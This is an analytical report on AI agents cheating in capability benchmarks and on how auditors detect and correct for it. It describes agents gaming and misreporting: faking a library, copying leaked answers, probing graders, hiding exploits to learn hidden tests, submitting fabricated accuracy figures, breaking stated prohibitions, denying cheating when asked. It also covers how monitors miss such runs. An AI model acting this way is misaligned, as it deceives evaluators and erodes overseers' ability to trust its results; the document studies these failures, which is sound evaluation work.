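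A script can meet this condition without attacking anything. In one task, the agent could not start the vulnerable program because a required package was missing. It wrote a script that searched the source code for the faulty line and reported success if the line was there. The script also staged a small demonstration that did not use the program. The patch removes the faulty line, so the script gave the right result on both the vulnerable and patched versions and passed.

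The second case is more debatable. The task involved a program that unpacks archives without checking whether a file would land outside the intended folder. When the agent tried a malicious archive, the installed unpacking library blocked it. The agent then replaced the library with a fake one that allowed the attack, and the grader accepted the result. The attack showed that the program has no check of its own, but not that anyone could exploit it with the real library in place.

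On Terminal-Bench 2.0, one developer's scaffold had supplied answers to the tasks. In roughly 900 runs from six other scaffolds, the researchers found only one attempt to cheat. An agent that was supposed to rewrite a COBOL program in Python instead altered the original program and its input data, apparently to make the expected output easier to produce. The attempt failed because the grader required the Python file and restored the inputs before testing.

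### Attempts by all five models in AISI's tests

AISI's cybersecurity evaluations also ask agents to find flags, and each task has a defined scope and rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope or takes a forbidden action to reach the goal by a shortcut. A language model read the full transcripts and labeled whole runs and individual actions. AISI did not prompt the agents to cheat.

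All five models attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 is based on 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points if the runs are independent. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is probably real.

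AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of attempts. It concludes that the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well, substantially affect that rate. This is plausible, but five models from two companies are too few to separate the effect of training from that of capability.

The most common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In other evaluations too, agents have targeted the systems surrounding the test after being given unsolvable or misconfigured tasks.

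These rates count attempts to cheat, so they do not show that AISI's published scores are too high. AISI's staff review the transcripts behind those scores by hand, and to the best of their knowledge no model has cheated successfully without being caught. This review takes time and cannot always make a result usable. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's independent evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

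### Asking the agent, or reading its reasoning

AISI also tested whether evaluators could avoid this work by asking the models what they had done. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a real misunderstanding. An evaluator who relied on these answers would miss many attempts, whether or not the model meant to mislead.

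The agents' written reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much it reasons before each step, wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

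Models sometimes broke the rules even after reasoning about them. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about whether using a certain interface would violate the instructions, then took a different action that they also prohibited. Evaluators need the record of commands and tool outputs because the agent's own account may leave out the prohibited action.

### When a look-up counts as cheating

The same action can be a sensible solution in one setting and cheating in another. A company would be glad if its agent got rid of a bug by installing a newer version of the library in which someone else had fixed it, but this wouldn't show that the agent can debug. Similarly, flooding a server is a real way to take it offline, so GPT-4o's run would be a fair pass in a test of whether agents can disrupt servers. But CVE-Bench is meant to measure whether they can exploit a particular vulnerability.

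Cybench is harder to judge because its makers permitted network access, so an agent that searched for a walkthrough did not necessarily break a rule. The makers found no leaked answers in their own runs. Stein and colleagues count the 16 look-ups as cheating because the agents did not solve the challenges independently. One could defend all 16 as valid passes if the score were meant to show only that an agent with internet access can obtain the flags of old, public challenges. But people use Cybench scores to judge whether a model could break into systems for which no walkthrough exists, and for that purpose the 16 passes are misleading.

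AISI's definition of cheating gives more weight to the rules than Hamin and Edelman's does. An agent that attacks a forbidden machine and learns nothing has cheated under AISI's definition but not under Hamin and Edelman's, because it has not solved the task in a way that undermines the measurement. This difference is another reason not to compare AISI's 14.1% with CAISI's 0.3% and conclude that cheating has increased almost fiftyfold.

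### Why the counts are lower bounds

CAISI and AISI both describe their rates as lower bounds, because their monitors may have missed cases. Human reviewers who check only flagged transcripts can remove false alarms, but they cannot find cheating in unflagged ones. CAISI's threshold also excludes cases the reviewer models were unsure about. AISI estimated how many cases its monitor missed by testing it on examples people had found by hand, but those may be easier to recognize than the cases people overlooked.

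How much a search misses depends on the model running it. In the Terminal-Bench audit, Stein and colleagues had confirmed two tasks in which the scaffold supplied the answer. Meerkat found neither when it ran on GPT-5.4-mini, one on GPT-5.4, and both on Claude Opus 4.6.

Some undeserved passes leave little or no trace in a transcript. An agent has to run a command to download a solution, but writing one it learned in training requires no such command. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had learned about Django's "edit_only" parameter because the model mentioned the later Django version in its reasoning. If the model had written the code without comment, the repair would have looked ordinary to a reviewer.

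However, a count is a lower bound only if the flagged cases are real. People confirmed CAISI's successful cases and the 16 on Cybench. CAISI does not describe the same check for failed attempts, some of which may have been harmless, such as editing a local copy of a program to see how it behaves. AISI adjusted its monitor several times to reduce false alarms but does not report the remaining rate. In the Cybench audit, 9 of 36 flagged runs were false alarms. If the same share applied to GPT-5.4's 67 flagged runs, about 50 would be real, and the rate would be 10.6%, not counting any the monitor missed.

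The bounds also apply only to the models and setups the auditors examined. CAISI found no run in which Claude Opus 4 read the fix in the repository history on SWE-bench Verified, but Datacurve classified more than 12% of the reviewed SWE-bench Pro runs by two later Claude models as cheating.

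## Scores recomputed after suspect runs were removed

Evaluators who find suspect runs must then decide what the score should have been. For IQuest-Coder-V1, counting every suspect run as a failure would have made the score far too low. The same problem arose twice in 2026. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, some scaffolds gave agents the answers, and in a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent found loopholes itself.

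### Pilot: test files in the agent's environment

*Terminal-Bench* describes version 2.0 of the benchmark as 89 command-line tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution, and tests that check the result. The agent is supposed to work without seeing the tests. Pilot, a scaffold from QuantFlow, copied each task's test folder into the agent's environment during set-up, and the agent read the files in 415 of 429 runs.

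According to Terminal-Bench's maintainers, QuantFlow says it included the test folders by accident when it adapted code from its own automated testing system for the submission. This is plausible, because developers testing their own software normally want the tests next to the code.

The runs don't show how much reading the tests inflated Pilot's score. Removing the suspect runs would leave only 14 runs, too few to cover 89 tasks. The maintainers took the entry down and invited QuantFlow to submit again.

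### ForgeCode: notes that held answers

ForgeCode's scaffold led the Terminal-Bench leaderboard on March 30, 2026, with a score of 81.8%. Before a run, it loads a notes file, AGENTS.md, into the agent's instructions. Many coding agents use such files for project advice, but these notes were not part of the benchmark's tasks.

Stein and colleagues found the problem using their Meerkat search. They examined ForgeCode's 364 successful runs, and in 110 of them the agent mentioned the notes or "project guidelines". Many of the notes seem to have contained ordinary advice, such as how to install a package, but on two tasks they contained the answer.

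One of these tasks asks which language model led a public ranking for Scandinavian languages in August 2025. In all four successful runs, the agent searched the web and archived copies of the ranking but found no support for the answer it eventually gave. It then opened the notes, copied the answer from them, and checked it against the same file.

The other task supplies 10,000 rows of data and asks the agent to work out which variables influence which. The agent did not do this analysis in any of the five successful runs. It immediately wrote down the six correct links, and in its first message it attributed them to the guidelines.

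The 364 successes are 81.8% of 445 runs, or five runs for each of the 89 tasks. The corrected score depends on which runs count as suspect and what replaces them:

| Treatment of ForgeCode's runs | Successful runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 364 of 445 | 81.8% |
| The nine confirmed runs count as failures | 355 of 445 | 79.8% |
| Another scaffold's results replace the runs that mention the notes | about 319 of 445 | 71.7% |
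| All 110 successful runs that mention the notes count as failures | 254 of 445 | 57.1% |

Stein and colleagues calculated the 71.7% using replacement results from the next-best submission that used the same model, to estimate what the model would have achieved without the notes. The recalculated score moves ForgeCode from first place to fourteenth. Removing only the nine confirmed runs would still leave it slightly above the two best rival scaffolds in the audit, which scored 79%.

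The substitution may lower the score too much, because ForgeCode's scaffold could be better for legitimate reasons. The auditors list 12 tasks on which ForgeCode passed 54 of 60 runs and the other scaffold failed its only attempt, but a single failure is weak evidence that the model cannot do a task. The substitution may also miss runs that used the notes, because an agent can use them without mentioning them and many of the transcripts were shortened. Rerunning ForgeCode without the notes would give a more reliable score, as IQuestLab's second evaluation in clean containers did for its model.

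Faults in the benchmark also affect all these scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks and released the repairs as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

### Where ForgeCode's answers came from

Stein and colleagues call this developer cheating because they believe the scaffold supplied the notes. Terminal-Bench's maintainers say instead that ForgeCode's agent begins by writing the notes itself, and that in several runs it downloaded a solution from the internet and included it in them.

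The notes for the language-model task fit the auditors' account better. They contain the name of an earlier run, its score of zero, its wrong answer, and the expected answer. A solution from the internet would not normally include the result of a failed run, so this text probably came from the grading output. That doesn't rule out downloads on other tasks. The auditors could see only the parts of the notes that appeared in the transcripts, because ForgeCode had apparently not published the files.

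Under Terminal-Bench's new rules, the penalty depends on whether the agent found the answers itself or the submitter supplied them. If an agent exploits a loophole, for instance by finding a solution online, the maintainers call it reward hacking and score the run as zero. If the submitter changes the benchmark to the agent's advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks, the maintainers call it cheating and remove the whole submission. They then decide case by case whether the organization may submit again.

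The maintainers treated ForgeCode's affected runs as reward hacking and scored them zero. If the auditors are right that the scaffold supplied the answers, the same rules would call for removal.

OB-1, a scaffold from OpenBlock, was removed for storing encrypted solutions inside its program. The encryption makes an accident unlikely, and OpenBlock apologized publicly. OB-1 had also changed the time limits in an earlier submission to Terminal-Bench 1.0. OpenBlock said it hadn't known this was forbidden and soon resubmitted.

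Submitters must now provide a transcript of every successful run. An AI judge checks the transcripts for reward hacking, and submitters can challenge its findings. The maintainers plan to publish the judge so that developers can check their runs before submitting. They rely on automatic configuration checks and community reports to catch cheating by submitters.

Transcripts will make audits easier, but they may not show everything a scaffold gives an agent. In the data-analysis task, ForgeCode's scaffold put the notes into the agent's instructions, so the notes' contents never appeared in the transcripts. The auditors inferred the leak from what the agent wrote. If submitters had to publish the full instructions for each run, auditors could see much of what the transcripts leave out.

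### How a scaffold can leak answers by accident

Isolation usually protects a benchmark from the agent, but it helps less when the scaffold brings in the answers, which can happen by accident. In QuantFlow's explanation for Pilot, for example, code that is harmless in ordinary software testing copies the ground truth into a benchmark run.

Princeton University researchers run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which includes 307 programming-contest problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). A fault in the retrieval step inserted full solutions into the agent's prompt for 107 of these problems.

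A scaffold can legitimately use retrieval to find similar problems in a collection of solved ones and show them to the agent as worked examples. But if the collection also contains the problem under test, the closest match is that same problem with its solution. Developers have to exclude it explicitly, and there is no visible failure if they forget.

With solutions to 107 of the 307 problems leaked, an agent could pass 154 problems and score 50% while solving only 47 (23.5%) of the other 200. In this case evaluators can leave out the affected problems, because the scaffold inserted the solutions regardless of what the agent did. The score on the remaining 200 is a fair measure if they are about as hard as the 107.

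Accidental leaks are more likely when developers use coding agents to write scaffolds. A developer might give a coding agent the logs of failed runs and ask it to raise the benchmark score. If the logs include the expected answers, the agent's quickest way to do that is to copy them into the notes for the next run. The score then rises, and the cause may go unnoticed unless someone reads the notes. ForgeCode's notes on the language-model task look as if they were written this way, although the published evidence does not show who or what wrote them.

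Developers can reduce this risk by improving the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring it on another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models independently, chooses and adjusts a scaffold on a small development set before running the larger test set, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Advice written for particular development tasks then has little effect on the final score.

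### GPT-5.6 Sol: three results from one test

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR reports its results as a 50% time horizon, the task length at which it expects the agent to succeed half the time. It measures task length by the time a human expert needs rather than the time the agent takes. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of the successful attempts.

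METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task. If t is the human time, h the time horizon and b the steepness of the curve, the predicted success rate is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the success rate is 50%.

METR normally runs each task six times. Language models, keyword searches and people flag possible reward hacking, and several reviewers then check the flagged runs. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same type of scaffold.

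The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

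A moderate change in the success rate on long tasks can produce a gap this large. Suppose an agent passes 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of eight-hour tasks. The fitted curve reaches 50% at a time horizon of about 13 hours. If counting cheating as success raises the eight-hour figure to 80%, the curve becomes much flatter and the time horizon rises to about 280 hours, 22 times as long.

METR's longest tasks take a person about a day, so the 270-hour estimate extrapolates the curve far beyond the data. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, which rules out the two higher estimates. The 11.3-hour estimate is below that limit, but its confidence interval extends well above it, and the estimate depends on how many cheating runs the reviewers found and on scoring them all as failures. METR therefore does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

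The uncertainty about cheating is also large compared with that from other weaknesses in the method. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of scoring rule changes the result by a factor of about 24.

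That factor does not mean the model might be 24 times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal ratios of human time do not represent equal steps in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### The assumption behind each scoring rule

All three rules fill in a number that nobody observed: how often the agent would have succeeded in the suspect runs without the shortcut. Let n be the number of runs, k the number of suspect runs, s the number of successes among the others, and r the success rate the agent would have had in the suspect runs. Then

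corrected score = (s + rk) / n.

Counting suspect runs as failures sets their success rate, r, to 0, and counting them as successes sets it to 1. Dropping the k suspect runs from a total of n gives a score of s / (n − k), where s is the number of successes in the remaining runs. This is the same as assuming that r equals the success rate in the remaining runs.

For ForgeCode, n is 445, k is 110 and s is 254. If none of the failed runs also relied on the notes, the three rules give 57.1%, 81.8% and 75.8%. The auditors' substitution gives 71.7%, which corresponds to an r of about 0.59. Of these methods, only substitution uses evidence about r instead of fixing it in advance.

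METR's standard rule is likely to underestimate ability, because GPT-5.6 Sol could probably have solved some of the tasks honestly. The rule also mixes ability with the tendency to cheat, so if two models are equally capable, the one that cheats more gets a shorter time horizon. Even so, 11.3 hours is not a strict lower limit, because any cheating that the reviewers missed still counts as success.

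Counting cheating as success overestimates the abilities that the tasks are meant to test. If an agent extracts the answer to a ten-hour task, the ten hours are how long an honest solution takes a person, and the extraction may have been much easier. Cheating should therefore not count toward a time horizon. It should still be reported, because hiding an exploit in a submission can take skill, and that skill matters to anyone assessing how dangerous a model is.

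Dropping the runs is fair only if the agent cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. In the Cybench transcripts, some models searched for published solutions after their own attempts had failed, which suggests they cheat more on tasks they can't solve. If GPT-5.6 Sol behaves the same way, dropping its cheating runs mostly removes runs that would have failed and makes the estimate too high. METR also lost all its data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a capable model, which is why the upper end of the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

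Whether it is worse to score a model too high or too low depends on how people use the score. On a public leaderboard, counting suspect runs as failures protects honest competitors and gives developers a reason to fix their scaffolds. In a safety assessment, the same rule could make a dangerous model look weaker than it is. METR instead used OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. This avoids the scoring problem but relies partly on results supplied by the model's developer.

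Repeating the test with fewer opportunities or temptations to cheat would provide better evidence about r. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat. According to Transformer, OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior partly to the model interpreting users' instructions too permissively. If so, stating the limits more explicitly might reduce the number of disputed runs, although closing the loopholes would be more reliable.

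### METR's other evaluations

METR had also encountered reward hacking with GPT-5.4, which it added to its chart in April 2026. Smith, in an AI-generated news report, puts the model's time horizon at about 5.7 hours when reward hacking is counted as failure, and says the hacking significantly complicates the result.

Evaluators can also decline to publish an estimate. METR releases one for a public model only when it is confident in the estimate. After the May 2026 update, its chart still had none for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR also skips some models because it has limited capacity, so a missing estimate is not evidence of cheating.

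After the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure".

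## Controlled experiments: when agents use an opening

METR suspects that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. Transcripts of ordinary runs are a poor test of this because they differ in models, tools and tasks as well as instructions. In a controlled experiment, researchers give agents the same opening for cheating, change one condition at a time and count how often agents use the opening. The opening may already exist, such as a published solution, or the researchers may plant one.

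### The same 23 tasks under three prompts

The security company Dreadnode tested whether telling agents not to cheat stops them. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models from seven developers on the 23 medium-difficulty challenges in Cybench. The challenges come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, so solutions were available online. Every agent had a shell, Python, a file editor, and tools for searching the web and reading pages.

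The baseline prompt did not mention cheating. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search online for the solution or read the flag from configuration files. The severe prompt warned that the evaluation was monitored and listed prohibited actions, any of which would automatically fail the agent even if it had the correct flag.

Kouremetis and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and prompt once, which produced 1,518 transcripts. They audited all of them but excluded 23 from the results because Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without doing anything under the standard prompt.

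A language model first checked each transcript for cheating. It tended to overlook cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so the researchers added a program that searches for suspicious patterns. The model then reconsidered the cases where it and the program disagreed, and a person settled the rest. An agent counted as cheating if it searched the web for the challenge's solution or looked for the flag or evaluation files on its own machine. Looking up a general technique did not count.

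| | Baseline | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Runs with an attempt to cheat (share of runs) | 167 (33.0%) | 90 (18.6%) | 43 (8.5%) |
| All passes (share of runs) | 210 (41.5%) | 204 (42.2%) | 185 (36.6%) |
| Passes without cheating (share of runs) | 132 (26.1%) | 174 (36.0%) | 174 (34.4%) |
| Passes with cheating (share of passes) | 78 (37.1%) | 30 (14.7%) | 11 (5.9%) |

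The 33.0% is a share of all runs and includes failed attempts, while the 37.1% is a share of passes. Agents both cheated and passed in 15.4% of the baseline runs.

### How much cheating added to the score

Without the cheated passes, the average baseline score falls from 41.5% to 26.1%. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating. This assumes the agents would have failed all 78 challenges without cheating, the same assumption as in METR's standard scoring rule.

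Results under the other two prompts suggest the assumption is wrong. For the 21 models with valid runs under all three prompts, passes without cheating rose from 130 of 483 at baseline to 174 under the standard prompt and 173 under the severe one. These models can therefore solve about 36% of the challenges without detected cheating. Their baseline score, including cheated passes, was 42.4%, so cheating probably added about six percentage points.

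The difference is clearest for Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 19 challenges at baseline, only eight of them without cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated 2.4 times. Under the standard prompt it passed 20, all without cheating. GPT-5.4 had the largest inflation by their measure, five times, because it passed ten challenges at baseline but only two without cheating. Under the standard prompt it passed nine without cheating.

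The audit also counts a pass as cheated if the agent searched for a solution and found nothing useful, and Stein and colleagues found 11 similar runs in their own Cybench audit. But like other transcript audits, the audit can miss solutions that a model learned in training.

### What the instructions changed

The standard prompt cut attempts to cheat by almost half, and the severe prompt cut them by three quarters. Eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the severe prompt. In seven runs under that prompt, the agent mentioned the prohibition in its reasoning and then broke it.

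*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), Dreadnode's blog version of the study, reports that the instructions backfired on four models, which cheated more. The full paper is more cautious. On tasks where a model did not cheat under either of two prompts, the result still changed between pass and fail 18.9% of the time. The researchers used this rate to estimate how much results vary by chance, and they conclude that a difference of four tasks or fewer for one model may be noise.

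Most of the increases are smaller than that. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from one cheated pass to two under the standard prompt, and Qwen3 Coder Next went from none to two under the severe one. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest increase, from attempts on seven tasks to 16 under the standard prompt, but it made no attempts under the severe prompt. Its increase was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. The study therefore gives little reason to think instructions made any model cheat more.

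The methods also changed. Agents searched the web for solutions in 161 runs at baseline and 25 under the severe prompt, while they probed their own machine in 15 runs at baseline and 20 under the severe prompt. Seven models probed only under the severe prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the prompt redirected some cheating, but five more cases of probing in 506 runs is a small increase compared with the drop of 136 in runs with web searches. The severe prompt may also have given agents the idea of probing, since it names files that they must not read.

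### Why Dreadnode found far more cheating than CAISI

CAISI found that agents passed by cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs. Dreadnode's corresponding figure is 15.4%, about 50 times as high. The two audits differ in several ways, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

CAISI counted a case only if cheating led directly to the pass, and people confirmed each one, while Dreadnode counted every pass with a sign of cheating. Stein and colleagues found 27 successful runs with real attempts to cheat, and the published solution produced the pass in 16 of them. If the same share applied to Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes, about 46 would remain, or 9% of runs, which would still be 30 times CAISI's rate.

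Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the prompts in other evaluations may discourage cheating by default. But even under their own severe prompt, agents cheated and passed in 2.2% of runs, seven times CAISI's rate.

**Internet access.** CAISI's agents went online with ordinary coding tools, while Dreadnode gave its agents a search engine and a page reader. This difference probably matters a great deal, because agents searched the web in 96% of the baseline runs in which they cheated.

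CAISI's 2025 audit used logs from earlier evaluations, in which only GPT-5 and o3 passed by looking up answers. Most of the models Dreadnode tested are newer. The only one that never cheated, DeepSeek-R1-0528, is among the oldest, but it was also so weak that it passed at most one challenge under each prompt. Newer models alone are unlikely to explain the gap, since Stein and colleagues found cheating in only 3.4% of passes in a collection that included GPT-5.4.

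**Tasks.** Dreadnode used only medium-difficulty challenges, which are hard enough to make a published solution useful. CAISI's logs covered Cybench more broadly.

The most likely explanation is a combination of easy web search, newer models and a broader definition. Testing the older models with Dreadnode's search tools would show how much the tools contributed.

### ImpossibleBench: tests that contradict the task

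Dreadnode had to examine every transcript because an agent can also pass Cybench honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, avoids the need for this by altering coding tasks so that the tests contradict the description, which makes an honest pass impossible. In the invoice example, the description might ask the agent to subtract a discount once while a test expects the program to subtract it twice.

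An agent can pass only by violating the description, for example by changing the test or writing a special rule for the test's input, so the pass rate is the rate of successful cheating. By contrast, an agent that refuses the impossible requests in τ-bench should pass.

The design estimates q, the share of otherwise failed attempts in which an agent uses an exploit. BenchJack does not measure q. The earlier formula for the observed score was c + (1 − c)hq. Here c is 0 because the agent cannot truly solve any task. If it can exploit every task, h is 1 and the observed score equals q.

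Frontier models cheated often on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more. Kouremetis and colleagues report that stricter wording in the instructions reduced cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%, a sharper drop than on Cybench.

Neither Dreadnode nor AISI found a clear link between capability and cheating. Experimental design may explain why their results differ from those of experiments with contradictory tests. Any model can search for a walkthrough, and a strong model may not need one. But getting past a contradictory test takes some skill, and even strong models cannot pass it without cheating.

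Contradictory tests can also confuse an agent that isn't trying to cheat. A programmer who finds that a test contradicts a bug report might reasonably assume that the test is right, unless the instructions specify which takes precedence. Ordinary benchmark tasks are also mostly solvable, so agents less often reach the point where cheating is the only way to pass. For both reasons, the value of q from *ImpossibleBench* is probably too high for ordinary benchmarks.

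*EvilGenie* (2025), by Gabor and colleagues, uses solvable coding tasks and puts some test cases and the testing script in a folder that the agent can edit. It withholds up to ten other test cases without telling the agent. A program that passes the visible cases but fails the hidden ones may contain copied answers, although an ordinary bug can produce the same result.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark: shortcuts beside an honest route

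*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests whether agents take shortcuts in longer tasks that they could complete honestly. The tasks include searching logs, processing data and making programs faster. The agent works without internet access, and its prompt does not mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the agent's environment recomputes the correct result. Separate rules check the record of commands and file access for six kinds of exploit.

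In one task, the agent has to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 instead found a file the grader uses that already listed the entries, and copied them in two steps. The grader accepted the result because it was correct, but it counted as an exploit under the rules.

In another task, the agent has to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions and noticed that the script never opens the trained model. The agent then submitted an empty model file with made-up accuracy figures and passed the visible check. The hidden check recomputed the figures and exposed the false result.

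Across 13 models, the exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, while V3's relied mainly on example answers. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but the models' later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman treats the link as an association.

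The precise rates warrant some caution. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, so a single exploit in those 75 runs would give a rate of 1.3%. A rate of 0.6% must come from counting smaller units or weighting the results. The detection rules seem reliable for the exploits they cover. In a manual check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs, Thaman found three false alarms and no missed cases.

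Agents used exploits more often on harder tasks, including some models that almost never did so on the standard versions. Simple restrictions lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without reducing the number of correct results. In the log task, removing the grader's file was enough to make the same agent do the work honestly.

### Hack-Verifiable Environments: planted files and bugs in games

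*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants openings in 21 text-based games, including Wordle and Battleship. It gives the agent a simulated file system alongside each game and automatically records whether the agent uses an opening, so no person or language model has to interpret the transcript.

In single-player games, the file system may contain the solution, or source code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, it may let the agent read the opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

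Roth and colleagues define "hack rate" as the share of sessions in which the agent used an opening at least once, and this differs from BenchJack's hack rate. Each session in the main comparison has three games, and the agent remembers the earlier ones, so the share of individual games with an exploit may be much lower.

Across 12 models, this rate averaged 17.2%, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The type of opening made a large difference:

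| Planted opening | Average share of sessions in which agents used it |
|---|---|
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% |
| Opponent's instructions, which the agent can read | 17.5% |
| File with the solution | 12.7% |
| File that changes what the opponent sees | 3.8% |

Models also differed in which openings they used. GPT-5.4 never read the solution file but exploited the bug in 28% of sessions. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of sessions and the solution file in 10%. These figures are imprecise because the bug appears in only five games, and each model played five sessions of each game.

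To test the effect of difficulty, the researchers allowed fewer guesses in Wordle and made two puzzles longer. Most models cheated more on the harder versions. This is further evidence that dropping suspect runs, one of METR's three scoring rules, tends to make scores too high.

Forbidding cheating lowered the cheating rate for all five models tested but did not bring it to zero. Prompts that told the agent it would be replaced or punished for losing had a smaller effect, though the Claude and Gemini models did cheat less when given them.

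In another experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of earlier games. They often took several games to find the solution file, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call cheating "addictive", though a simpler explanation is that the agent's memory now includes the file's location.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives better experimental evidence that earlier cheating encourages more. Agents worked on tasks with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32%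 of agents that had seen only an empty record. Because the problem was new, they could not simply have copied a known answer. Leftover notes from earlier attempts can therefore distort a benchmark even if they contain no answers.

### Do newer models cheat less?

In December 2026, news reports said that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. Their figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the AI security company launched on December 1. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

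Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the results:

| Model | Reward-hacking score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The largest gaps are too wide to be chance, but small differences mean little. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

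The table gives some evidence that newer models cheat less. Claude Opus 5.5 scores about ten points lower than Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model scores far lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table does not show the reason, which may be that developers trained the models to cheat less or that the newer models are better at recognizing a planted opening.

Gray Swan also counts harmful behavior other than false passes. In one scenario, an agent that has to free up storage deletes a large file that another team still needs, which is different from copying a benchmark's answers. A score of 0.8% therefore does not mean that 0.8% of a model's benchmark passes are false.

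There is some evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 recognizes tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with an obvious planted shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When a sentence at the start of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

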